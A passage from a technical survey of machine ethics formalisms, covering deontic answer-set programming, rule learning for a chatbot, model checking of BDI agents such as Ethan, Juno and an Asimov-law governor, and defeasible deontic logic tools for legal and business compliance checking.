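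Gupta and colleagues use the same pattern for real exceptions. In one example, people must not eat with their fingers, but if they are served asparagus, they must. Hatschka and colleagues warn against treating such exceptions like rules for what to do once another rule has been broken. In their example, a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is better than one of another color, but still worse than no fence. A cottage by the sea is a real exception, so it may have a fence of any color.

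Odd loops work better when only certain excuses can cancel a duty. In another example from Gupta and colleagues, Jones must return a borrowed car by noon. If he falls ill in the morning and returns it at two, the program has an answer set that records the late return, and a proof tree traces the lateness to his illness. If he is late without an excuse, the program has no answer set. Their solver, s(CASP), works backward from a query without grounding the program first, which makes such proofs easy to print.

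Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints, which a solution may violate at a penalty. Each penalty has a weight and a level. The solver first minimizes the total weight at the highest level, then uses lower levels to break ties. Every program builds on the same eleven rules. These generate candidate answer sets that specify whether each action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. They exclude any answer set where an action is both obligatory and forbidden, where the agent omits an obligatory action, or where the agent performs a forbidden one. Each obligation or prohibition also carries a small penalty at level 1, which prevents the solver from adding unnecessary ones.

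In this style, the data rules look like this, with `:~` marking a weak constraint:

```
act(lawful).  act(erase).
:~ -O(lawful).              % weight 1, level 2
:~ Do(lawful), -F(erase).   % weight 1, level 2
:~ -Do(lawful), -O(erase).  % weight 1, level 2
-Do(lawful).
```

Each weak constraint penalizes an answer set in which a duty is missing. Because the company processed the data unlawfully, the core rules out `O(lawful)`, and the solver incurs one penalty at level 2. It avoids a second penalty by making erasure obligatory. Without the last line, the solver chooses lawful processing and keeping the data, since that incurs no penalty at level 2. So this encoding ranks the lawful world above the unlawful one, unlike Gupta and colleagues' encoding. But the core allows only duties that the agent fulfills, so the broken duty is recorded only as a penalty.

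Deontic equilibrium logic, which Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre introduced in 2023, adds obligation and prohibition to equilibrium logic, the logic underlying ASP. As *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) explains, equilibrium logic evaluates a program on a pair of sets ⟨H, T⟩, where H is a subset of T. Roughly, T contains what one assumes to be true, and H contains what the rules can justify under that assumption. A set T is an answer set if ⟨T, T⟩ satisfies the program and no pair ⟨H, T⟩ with a smaller H does. In the small program above, assuming both `keep` and `erase` disables both rules, so H can shrink to `unlawful` alone and the candidate fails. This definition also applies to formulas that aren't rules. *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (2019) extends it to explicit negation, written `-p`, and proves that the result still agrees with the rule-by-rule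 test.

The deontic version applies O and F only to single atoms, which makes an obligation something that an answer set can simply contain:

```
O(lawful).
F(erase) :- lawful.
O(erase) :- -lawful.
-lawful.
```

The answer set contains the duty `O(lawful)`, the breach `-lawful` and the new duty `O(erase)`, so the auditor can see all three together. However, these four lines do not make an agent comply, so a planner would need additional constraints to act on them.

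The encodings differ more clearly if the company commits a second breach by keeping the data it ought to erase.

| Encoding | After unlawful processing | If the company also keeps the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints | No answer set | No answer set |
| Constraints with an odd loop | The company erases the data | No answer set, unless the duty to erase has its own loop |
| Weak constraints | A duty to erase and one penalty at level 2 | No duty to erase and two penalties at level 2 |
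| Obligations as atoms | Both duties and the breach | Both duties and both breaches |

### What determines the penalties

Plato's dilemma, as Hatschka and colleagues present it, shows how levels resolve a conflict. A woman is obliged to meet a friend for dinner, but her child suddenly needs to go to the hospital, and she can't do both. In ASP, the duty to help the child in an emergency becomes a weak constraint at level 3, and the duty to meet the friend a weak constraint at level 2. A hard constraint excludes doing both.

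| What she does | Penalty at level 3 | Penalty at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the child | 0 | 1 |
| Meets the friend | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The solver compares level 3 first, so only the first row remains. The optimal answer set contains a duty to help the child and no duty to go to dinner.

The levels depend on which of two conflicting duties the designer judges more important. Hatschka and colleagues turn these judgments into numbers by first giving level 2 to duties that outrank no other duty. The designer sets those aside, gives level 3 to the duties that outrank none of the rest, and continues upward. This works only if the ranking contains no cycles. Weights usually stay at 1, but if several lesser duties together should equal a greater one, the designer can put them all on one level and give, say, three lesser duties a weight of 1 each and the greater duty a weight of 3.

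Levels can matter even when two duties don't directly conflict. Suppose the company in the data case is closing down and will erase the data either way. If it processes the data lawfully, it breaks the duty to keep them. If it processes them unlawfully, it breaks the duty of lawfulness but fulfills the duty to erase. With all three rules at level 2, as above, each option incurs the same penalty, so the solver ranks them equally. Putting the duty of lawfulness at level 3 makes the solver choose lawful processing, but a designer who had looked only for conflicting actions might not think to do so.

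Other paradoxes disappear because the language leaves out the kind of duty that causes them. In Ross's paradox, standard deontic logic derives from "you ought to mail the letter" that you ought to mail it or burn it, a duty you could apparently fulfill by burning it. In Hatschka and colleagues' encoding, an answer set contains duties only about single actions, so this either-or duty cannot appear. The program has two optimal answer sets. Both contain a duty to mail the letter, but in one the agent also burns it. Adding a constraint against doing both removes that answer set.

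The method becomes cumbersome when a duty concerns a state of affairs instead of an action. To ensure that a child stays dry, the program has to cover rain, puddles and everything else that might make the child wet, in addition to the act of pouring water on the child. Even in the video game Pac-Man, where Hatschka and colleagues tested the method, simple norms required many weak constraints.

### Duties and prices

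A critic may object that penalties treat moral duties like fees. If breaking a promise carries a penalty of 1 and the alternative carries a penalty of 2, the solver breaks the promise, and the calculation would be the same if the penalties were parking fees. The objection is strongest against systems that add up all penalties. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, propose one such system and describe its perspective as "sort of utilitarian". In their example, a self-driving car should move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not do so if a cyclist is there (weight 2). When the car can't tell whether there is a cyclist, the system assumes the worst case and the car stays where it is. But three separate duties of weight 1 in favor of moving would reverse the decision. The proposal has no solver yet, although Engesser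 and Ciabattoni show how to translate many such problems into a standard optimization task.

Priority levels address this part of the objection. If the duty to the cyclist is on a higher level, no number of lower-level duties can outweigh it. However, this makes the ranking rigid, since even the slightest difference at a high level overrides everything below it. Duties on the same level still trade off against each other. Levels also make any two solutions comparable, but Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that some sets of norms may require solutions that can't be ranked against each other. They suggest trying solvers with other ways of expressing preferences.

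Another reply appeals to contrary-to-duty norms. A company that has processed data unlawfully still has to erase them, whereas someone who pays a price normally owes nothing more. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that breaking both duties incurs a larger penalty than breaking only the first, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. Some conflicts also disappear when the designer writes the agent's uncertainty into the norms. In a revised version of the car example, the car must move right if it can rule out a cyclist and must not move right otherwise. The two norms never apply together, so their weights no longer matter.

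### Learning rules from examples

So far, people have written all the rules by hand. This is difficult when the source is a company's code of ethics, which may require honesty without saying what counts as dishonest. Dyoub and colleagues propose learning the missing rules with inductive logic programming, which takes background knowledge and labeled examples and searches for rules that imply the positive examples but not the negative ones.

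Their test domain is a customer-service chatbot. It starts with a few rules, such as that giving incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then enters customers' questions and the chatbot's answers, and labels each answer as ethical or unethical. After these have been translated into logical facts, a learning tool called ILED revises its rules one case at a time. Dyoub and colleagues work through six cases, of which the first four change or test the rules most clearly:

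| The chatbot's answer | Trainer's label | Rules after this case |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| Makes a claim with supporting evidence | Not unethical | An answer without supporting evidence is unethical |
| Tells customers they will get fat without the product, which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | Unchanged |
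| Exploits emotions without spreading a false belief | Not unethical | An answer is also unethical if it spreads a false belief |

The program needs very few examples, but each label has a large effect. Dyoub and colleagues say they want the chatbot to learn not to manipulate customers through fear or sadness. Yet the trainer accepts the fourth answer, so the learned rules allow the chatbot to exploit emotions as long as it has evidence and spreads no false belief. The method also assumes that something else has already identified which sentences exploit emotions, and identifying them is much of the difficulty.

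Dyoub and colleagues used a small set of examples, reported no accuracy figures, and left testing in real conversations to future work. Earlier systems applied inductive logic programming to choices between duties. MedEthEx, for instance, learned from medical dilemmas when one action is preferable, and EthEl applied the approach to reminding elderly patients to take their medication.

Dyoub and colleagues (2020) add that ethicists should approve any rules a program learns. Such a review is practical with rules this short. An ethicist who read the chatbot's two learned rules would see at once that neither mentions emotions.

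## Model checking the choices of agent programs

When a program acts repeatedly in a changing environment, its next step depends on everything it has perceived so far. Reading the rules is not enough to check such a program, because there are too many possible sequences to go through by hand. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their co-authors use a model checker, which tests a property against every possible run.

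Their programs are BDI agents. Such an agent stores beliefs (statements it treats as true, which may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). The programmer also supplies plans. With names simplified, an uncrewed aircraft might have this one:

```
+!avoid_collision : { B phase(avoid) } <- route(turn_right), follow, wait
```

When the agent acquires the goal of avoiding a collision and believes (B) that it is in the avoidance phase of its flight, it requests a route to the right, follows it and waits to see whether the danger passes.

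### How AJPF explores every run

The model checker is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). It belongs to the MCAPL framework, which also contains tools for building interpreters for BDI languages. The interpreter runs inside a special Java virtual machine, a program that executes Java code and can return to earlier points in a run. The search works like this:

1. The agent runs until it looks for new information.
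2. The virtual machine records the state and supplies one possible combination of perceptions.
3. The agent continues until it finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined.
4. The virtual machine goes back to the last point with an untried combination and supplies that one.
5. The search ends when no combinations are left, or when a run breaks the property. AJPF then returns that run as a counterexample.

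For agents written in languages with such an interpreter, AJPF executes the program itself, so there is no separate model that might differ from it. But this kind of checking is typically much slower than ordinary model checking, as Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) note in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*.

Properties combine operators for time with operators for the agent's attitudes. □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", while B, G and I stand for belief, goal and intention. A search-and-rescue robot should satisfy this one:

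□(B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free))

Whenever the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

The formula refers only to what the robot believes and intends. Dennis and colleagues check □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. In a talk, Fisher (2015) described the subject of such a proof as "what it tries to do and why it decided to try". A robot with a faulty sensor can satisfy □B¬bad while driving into a wall. To prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, AJPF would need an accurate model of the rubble, the motors and the sensors.

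### Ethan and the least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft. They wrote its controlling agent in Ethan, a BDI language that they had extended with ethical principles. They assume that the agent's ordinary plans, which follow the Rules of the Air, are ethical. Ethical reasoning begins only when no plan applies or the agent's plans have failed. The agent then requests new plans from an outside planner, which annotates each plan with the principles it might break.

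A policy ranks the principles for each phase of flight, with higher numbers for more serious breaches. To compare two plans, the agent first compares the most serious principle that each would break. If these have the same rank, it compares how many principles of that rank each plan breaks, and then moves down to the next rank. The probability and extent of a breach do not affect the comparison.

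Dennis and colleagues worked out three emergencies with a former air force navigator and a private pilot.

| Emergency | Options, with the ranks of the principles they break | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left into runway lights (1, 2); turn right toward a person (1, 3); continue toward a crewed aircraft (4) | Turn left |
| An intruder approaches head-on, and turning right has failed | Turn left (2); return to base (4); make an emergency landing (2, 3, 4) | Turn left, then return to base |
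| Fuel runs low | Land near power lines (1, 2, 3, 4); in a field with people (2, 5); on an empty road (2, 4) | Land on the road |

They ran AJPF on the second emergency and let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan might succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one for each principle. For example, if the chosen plan risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3), then every untried plan risks either that or hitting an aircraft (rank 4). Each proof for this 2013 prototype covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an iMac. The later journal article *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), presents a general framework and shows that the agent chooses the available plan it believes is most ethical.

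The four properties are weaker than that description. Once turning left has failed, the agent should return to base, since an emergency landing breaks the same rank-4 principle as returning does, plus two others. But an agent that chose the emergency landing would also pass all four checks, because the worst violation is equally serious in both options. Dennis and colleagues mention that similar properties could cover such cases.

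Even a complete set of such properties would only test whether the agent's choices follow its policy. In the printed code for the brake failure, the ranks are reversed, so damage to the agent's own aircraft is the most serious breach and hitting a crewed aircraft is the least serious. This is presumably a mistake, since the agent reportedly turned left. An agent with the printed ranks would continue straight and hit the other aircraft, and a model checker would correctly confirm that it had chosen the least bad plan under its policy.

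Ethan could handle the data rules by treating unlawful processing as a context. In that context, keeping the data breaks a principle and erasing them does not, so the agent erases them. This avoids the contradiction from standard deontic logic because the agent compares only the plans still open to it, none of which includes the earlier breach. The comparison therefore leaves no record of the breach for an auditor.

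### A robot that simulates the consequences

Ethan's planner needs annotations listing the principles each plan might break, and in the experiments the programmers wrote these by hand. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol had built a robot that predicts consequences on its own. Its "consequence engine" simulates each available action and scores the outcome for everyone involved, for instance 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole.

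Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine as a program that AJPF can check. The engine scores the harm each action would cause. For example, driving straight to the goal might let a human fall into a hole (human 10, robot 0), while moving into the human's path would cause a collision (human 4, robot 4). The engine gives humans priority, so it keeps only the actions with the lowest human score, in this case the collision. If several actions tie, it compares their robot scores. The robot then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

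This order is as rigid as the priority levels in answer-set programs. Dennis and colleagues point out that the engine cannot let a robot move slightly too close to someone in order to avoid its own destruction. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can lead the robot into a position where every next move is bad.

To test the engine, Dennis and colleagues built a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance per step of moving toward the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because in some states the hole lies between the robot and the second human, so the robot can't reach that human in time. Dennis and colleagues then proved the weaker property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe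 path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen.

This property holds for both humans partly by accident. Whenever both moved toward the hole together on the grid, the robot had no safe path to the second human, so the property did not apply. If there had been a safe path, the robot would probably have saved one human and abandoned the other, which would break the property.

The team also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never falls into the hole, and the second falls with probability 0.71875, so both stay out about 28% of the time. Winfield's group had run the original engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and used two more e-pucks as the humans.

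| Outcome with two humans in danger | Grid model | e-puck trials |
|---|---|---|
| At least one stays out of the hole | 100% | About 58% |
| Both stay out of the hole | About 28% | 9% |

The e-pucks needed time to travel, and noise and starting positions affected which "human" moved first. On the grid, the robot crosses the arena in one step, but its first move always takes it to the far corner, putting the hole between it and the second human. The probabilities are exact for the grid but poor predictions for the physical robots.

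### The house that would not evacuate

The consequence engine has one fixed order of priorities. Juno, a later system, lets an agent use different ethical theories and adjust its values to the context. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built it by placing an existing ethical reasoner, HERA, inside a BDI agent (*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*). Their example is a smart home that can turn on the lights, start a games console or evacuate the house. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night and people are awake", and a set of changes to the home's values or background facts.

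The theories lead to different behavior. When noisy children disturb a parent who wants to watch television, a utilitarian home starts the console, but a Kantian home doesn't, because that would use the children merely as a means to the parent's viewing. The Kantian home does start the console if the parent is wrapping presents, since the children benefit from that goal.

For both homes, AJPF checked every sequence of changing contexts and proved □(B fire → ◇D evacuate), where D means that the agent attempts the action. This guarantee is limited because ◇ sets no deadline and an attempted evacuation counts even if nobody can see the way out.

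The trouble came with a third theory, the doctrine of double effect. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a home that refused to evacuate during a fire at night. A simplified version of its model contains these causal rules:

- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
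- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

Safety has a utility of 10. The lights being on has a utility of −1, because they use electricity. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad.
2. It has no bad intended consequence.
3. It has at least one good intended consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The utilities of all its consequences add up to more than zero.

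HERA tests condition 4 with a counterfactual, as QUALM does, instead of deleting formulas as in DCEC. At night, with a fire in the house, conditions 4 and 5 alone exclude all four options:

| Option | Result | Total utility | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | People stay in danger | 0 | 5 |
| Turn on the lights | People stay in danger | −1 | 5 |
| Attempt an evacuation | Nobody can see to leave | 0 | 5 |
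| Do both | People leave safely | −1 + 10 = 9 | 4 |

The last option fails because a bad consequence is a means to a good one. The lights have a negative utility, but without them people could not see, would not leave and would not be safe. Assigning any higher utility to safety would not change this verdict. When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing by default.

By day, the home could attempt the evacuation without the lights. The total would be 10 and nothing bad would happen, so conditions 4 and 5 would both hold, and a daytime fire drill would not have revealed the problem.

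The designers of Juno could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights being on, with a utility of −1, and giving the lights themselves a utility of 0. The total for doing both is still 9, but electricity use is now a side effect, because people could still see if the lights used no power, so Condition 4 no longer blocks the evacuation.

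The printed model also lists no intended consequence with a positive utility, so every action breaks condition 3 as well. Making people's safety an intended consequence of the evacuation would fix this, and the full model may already include this.

The repair works for lights because the bad effect is separable from the good one. It would not help a home that had to break a lock to let people out. Breaking the lock is both the damage and the means of opening the door, so condition 4 would forbid the rescue. The formal version treats every negative number as an evil that nobody may use as a means, which also rules out trivial harms that any reasonable person would accept. A better repair might apply condition 4 only to serious harms, but then someone has to decide which harms are serious.

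### Asimov's laws as a governor

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a governor that sits between a robot's task planning and its movements. They tested it with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, while acknowledging the laws' flaws. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two.

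The governor first simulates the tasks that the robot's controller suggests. If all of them leave a human too close to danger, it generates three more tasks that would each place the robot in the human's path. It then compares the tasks two at a time, first by the human's distance from danger, then by how well the robot reaches its objective, and then by the robot's own distance from danger. If two tasks are still tied, it chooses the one with the shorter walk or the longer wait, depending on how close the human is to danger.

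Each comparison has a threshold, and two tasks count as equal if both meet it. In the experiments, 1.5 meters from a dangerous object counted as far enough. These thresholds are ethical choices too, since a different one could make the robot protect itself in cases where it would otherwise obey.

Bremner and colleagues tested the governor on two humanoid NAO robots, one of which played the human. In one trial, nobody was at risk and nobody had given an order, but the governed robot's own objective was a dangerous object, and the robot went to a safe object instead. The robot logs its beliefs, the rules it applied and the results of its comparisons so that investigators can reconstruct a decision.

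For the formal check, the team translated the governor's Python code into a form that AJPF can run. The governor received two or three tasks, and AJPF supplied every possible set of annotations showing which task was better under each law. Dennis and Fisher report that if the governor chose a task that violated the third law, every other available task violated the first or second. Because the annotations came from AJPF, the result does not depend on the robot's simulator, and it is not evidence that the simulator predicts human movements correctly.

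### State explosion

These checks all involve only a few options because each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations AJPF may have to try whenever the agent looks for new information. This exponential growth is called state explosion.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the consequence engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes. This gives 16 yes-or-no facts and 65,536 combinations, and a fifth action would raise the number of combinations to more than a million. Using AJPF, they proved, among other things, that the engine selects an action that lets a human fall only if every other action would too.

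The number of combinations grows even faster for the Asimov governor. Under each law, either task in a pair may be better, or they may be equal. If these results can vary independently for all three laws, two tasks give 27 combinations, three give 19,683 and four give about 387 million. Since the governor compares tasks in pairs, checking three tasks may be enough to expose most mistakes in its rules, though a proof for three tasks does not extend to four.

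Researchers have several ways to keep the search manageable:

- Replace numbers with comparisons. Exact distances could create an infinite search, so AJPF sees only whether one task is better than another.
- Check each agent separately, then combine the results by ordinary logical deduction.
- Leave out the physical world and supply every combination of perceptions instead. This avoids modeling motors and weather but adds combinations that could never occur.

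Impossible combinations of annotations can cause false alarms as well as extra work. For example, unrestricted annotations could make task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. The governor would then find no best task and select nothing, although consistent measurements would never produce such a cycle. Designers can exclude these cases by stating assumptions about the inputs, and the proof then depends on those assumptions.

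### Verification and validation

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) uses the standard software engineering distinction between verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that developers built the right product. The proofs about Ethan, the consequence engine and the Asimov governor are mostly verification, because they compare an agent's choices with rules that its designers supplied.

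Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample to some researchers' hope that the question of values can be settled by asking the people affected to approve the rules in advance. Each line of its model looks sensible, and a resident could easily have approved it without noticing that it forbids evacuation at night. They recommend also checking specific scenarios in which people agree on the right answer. In one such check, an aircraft making an emergency landing had any combination of four sites available, and AJPF confirmed that it would land on a public road only if there was no empty field. Model checking tests the values very thoroughly in this way, but only for scenarios that someone has thought of, and it cannot settle dilemmas on which people disagree.

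The agent's beliefs about the world need separate validation. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) observe that case studies in this field either interpret evidence in very simple ways or supply the facts in advance. Ronald Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons, for instance, assumed that the system could identify targets accurately. If the system mistakes a civilian for a soldier, correct reasoning about the laws of war will not prevent the attack.

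Luckcuck calls the difference between a model of the environment and the real one the "reality gap". The e-puck trials show how large it can be. A crude model can still help find bugs, even if it gives the wrong probability of saving someone. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that had occurred in a robot's field test.

These methods suit nuclear sites, where regulators want evidence about a robot's decisions before it enters. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a system for a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. The rover measures radiation at a series of waypoints, keeps its distance from the storage drums and avoids highly radioactive areas when it can. A BDI agent makes the main decisions, so AJPF could check them. Neural networks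 would be limited to narrower jobs such as recognizing objects, where their errors are easier to contain. A learned policy that made the main decisions would need other safeguards, such as a monitor that checks its actions as it runs.

An inspector could also ask the rover why it can't go to a particular waypoint. The agent would try out the instruction internally, without moving, and report that the waypoint is too close to a drum. The inspector would get an answer in ordinary language, but this method tests one instruction at a time, whereas AJPF covers every combination of perceptions. The answer still relies on the rover's map, so it would be wrong if someone had moved the drum. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system when they described it.

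## Rule engines for legal and business compliance

A company can follow its own written procedure exactly and still break the law if the procedure allows a sequence of steps that leads to a breach nobody foresaw. Guido Governatori, who co-wrote KED, and his colleagues in Australia built tools that look for such sequences. The tools use defeasible deontic logic, a rule language designed to handle the exceptions and penalties common in legal texts.

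### How the engine proves an obligation

The input is a theory with three parts: a set of facts F, a set of rules R, and a superiority relation, written t > s when rule t is stronger than rule s. Rules come in three strengths, which Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021), in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, illustrate with a whale:

- A strict rule has no exceptions: whales are mammals.
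- A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it: mammals live on dry land.
- A defeater only blocks a conclusion. If "whales do not live on dry land" is a defeater, the engine cannot conclude that a whale lives on land, but it does not conclude the opposite either.

A defeasible rule can also create a duty or a permission. For example, ¬l ⇒ O e means that if the company has processed the data unlawfully, it normally ought to erase them.

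Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, state exactly when the engine may conclude that q is obligatory, which they write as +∂O q. Let R[q] be the rules whose conclusion is q, and R_O[q] those that make q obligatory:

```
+∂O q  if  Oq ∈ F, or all of these hold:
  (1)  O¬q, ¬Oq and P¬q are not in F
  (2)  ∃ r ∈ R_O[q]:  r is applicable
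  (3)  ∀ s ∈ R[¬q]:   s is discarded, or
                      ∃ t ∈ R[q]: t is applicable and t > s
```

A duty q is provable if it is already among the facts, or if an applicable rule supports it and every opposing rule is either discarded or overridden. A rule is applicable when all its conditions hold and discarded when any of them fails. A stronger rule for q must override each applicable opposing rule, but it need not be the rule that first supported q. If the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater, only an obligation rule can override it.

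The data rules translate directly:

- r1: ⇒ O l (process the data lawfully)
- r2: ¬l ⇒ O e (if the processing was unlawful, erase them)
- r3: l ⇒ O ¬e (if it was lawful, keep them)
- Fact: ¬l

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Rule r1 has no conditions, so it applies, and no rule supports ¬l. Hence +∂O l.
2. Rule r2 applies because ¬l is a fact. The only opposing rule is r3, which needs l as a fact, so the engine discards it. Hence +∂O e.
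3. No applicable rule supports ¬e, so the engine refutes a duty to keep the data, written −∂O ¬e.

The company therefore learns that it ought to erase the data, and an auditor can see both the duty to process data lawfully and the fact that violates it. Neither system E nor constrained input/output logic derives both duties.

The contradiction from standard deontic logic does not arise because r3 requires lawful processing to have happened, not just a duty to process lawfully. If a designer instead wrote r3 as O l ⇒ O ¬e, r2 and r3 would both apply, neither would be stronger, and the engine would derive no duty to erase and no duty to keep. Adding r2 > r3 would restore the duty to erase.

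Governatori and colleagues prove that nothing can be derived as both obligatory and forbidden, as long as the superiority relation has no cycles and the facts contain no conflicting duties or permissions. Conflicting rules therefore never produce unrelated duties, but the conflict can be hard to notice. In one of their examples, vehicles must not enter a park, but in an emergency they must. If nobody has ranked the two rules, the engine derives neither a duty nor a prohibition for an ambulance. The output looks the same as if no rule covered ambulances, whereas Isabelle would have reported a contradiction.

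### Exceptions and compensation

Australia's consumer credit law shows how a legal exception works. Section 29 of the National Consumer Credit Protection Act prohibits credit activity without a licence, with a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Governatori and colleagues write this as two rules, with r2 > r1:

- r1: ⇒ O (¬credit_activity ⊗ pay_2000_units)
- r2: licence ⇒ P credit_activity

The symbol ⊗ links elements into a compensation chain. The first element is obligatory, and if the person violates it, the next becomes obligatory as compensation. A licence defeats the prohibition, so a licensed lender does not incur the penalty.

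Obligations linked in a chain, where each compensates for a breach of the one before, give a different compliance result from the same obligations written as separate rules. Suppose a contract requires payment within 7 days, then 5% interest if the customer misses that deadline, then 10% if the customer doesn't pay the 5%. A customer who pays with 10% interest has complied with the contract if its terms are written as a single chain, but has breached it twice if they are written as three separate rules. For this reason, Governatori (2020), in *Digital Legislation*, distinguishes compensatory norms from ordinary contrary-to-duty norms.

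The data rules need the ordinary kind, because writing them as ⇒ O (l ⊗ e) would mean that a company could make up for unlawful processing by erasing the data, which is not the case under the GDPR.

Chains also depend on complete records. Under the 2012 definition, the engine moves along a chain whenever the required item is missing from the facts, even if no fact shows that the person failed to do it. If a person has no licence and their file does not mention credit activity, the engine derives a duty to pay 2,000 penalty units, because the fact ¬credit_activity is missing. To avoid this, the user has to state that the person did not engage in credit activity.

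### The tools

| Tool | What it accepts | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| SPINdle | A defeasible theory | The conclusions that follow, including duties |
| Turnip | Declared terms, rules, priorities and the facts of a case | What the rules imply for that case |
| Regorous | A business process with annotated tasks, and a rule set | The paths, tasks, rules and obligations involved in each breach |
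| Houdini-2.0 | A defeasible deontic theory | The obligations, permissions and prohibitions in force, and plain conclusions |

SPINdle is an open-source engine, and Regorous calls it to find out which duties apply. Turnip is a later language for people who encode legislation. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, explain that coders must declare every term before using it, usually with a description in plain English. The data rules would look roughly like this:

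```
Atom controller "a company that holds personal data"
Atom lawful     "the company processed the data lawfully"
Atom erase      "the company erases the data"

r1: controller => [O] lawful
r2: ~lawful    => [O] erase
r3: lawful     => [F] erase
```

Besides [O], [P] and [F], Turnip has [E] for exemptions and `>>` for ranking one rule above another. It can also calculate with numbers and dates, for instance to test whether 70 years have passed since a publication.

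Houdini, a newer engine, began as a Java program for defeasible logic without duties. *Houdini (unchained)* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues) presented that program as the first stage of a longer plan, and *The architecture of a reasoning system for Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) then described the deontic version. Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, instead wrote the logic's proof conditions as an answer-set program, so that a standard solver can do the reasoning.

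### Checking a business process

Regorous checks a procedure before anyone carries it out. A business process is a set of tasks joined by connectors, such as a choice between two branches, and each way through it is a path. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, describes the method. An analyst first annotates each task with its effects. The program then works as follows:

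1. It generates a path through the process.
2. It goes through the tasks in order and keeps a running description of the situation. If a task's effect conflicts with an earlier one, the newer effect replaces it.
3. After each task, it asks SPINdle which obligations come into force, and adds them to those carried over from earlier tasks.
4. It marks each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and checks whether later tasks compensate for any violation.
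5. It repeats this for every other path.

What counts as a violation depends on the type of obligation. These examples come from the complaint-handling rules in Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code:

| Type | Example | When the supplier violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Acknowledge a complaint made by phone immediately | It does not do so during that task |
| Achievement | Acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days | It has not done so by the deadline |
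| Maintenance | Take no credit action over a disputed sum while the complaint is open | It fails to comply at any point in that period |

Some achievement obligations allow early performance. A person may have to report a movement of cash before it takes place, whereas nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. Some also remain in force after they are violated, so a supplier that misses the two-day deadline must still acknowledge the complaint.

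To take the data rules as a small example, suppose the company collects data, analyzes them with or without the customer's consent, and then archives or erases them. Collecting the data makes "stored" true, and erasing them makes it false. Analysis with consent makes "lawful" true, and analysis without consent makes it false. Lawful processing is a punctual obligation, erasing the data is an achievement obligation due by the end of the process, and keeping the data is a maintenance obligation that starts with the analysis.

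| Path | Duty to process lawfully | Duty that follows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, archive | Fulfilled | Keep: maintained | Compliant |
| Consent, erase | Fulfilled | Keep: violated | Not compliant |
| No consent, erase | Violated | Erase: achieved | Compliant only if erasing counts as compensation |
| No consent, archive | Violated | Erase: violated | Not compliant |

In Governatori's terms, this process is partially compliant, because at least one path breaks no rule. In a fully compliant process, no path breaks a rule. The article uses "weakly compliant" in two senses. In the formal definition, the term describes a path on which the company has compensated for every violation, but in the account of the algorithm, it describes a process with at least one compliant path. A manager who reads "weakly compliant" in a report would want to know whether the company has compensated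 for its violations or whether some of its staff will break the law.

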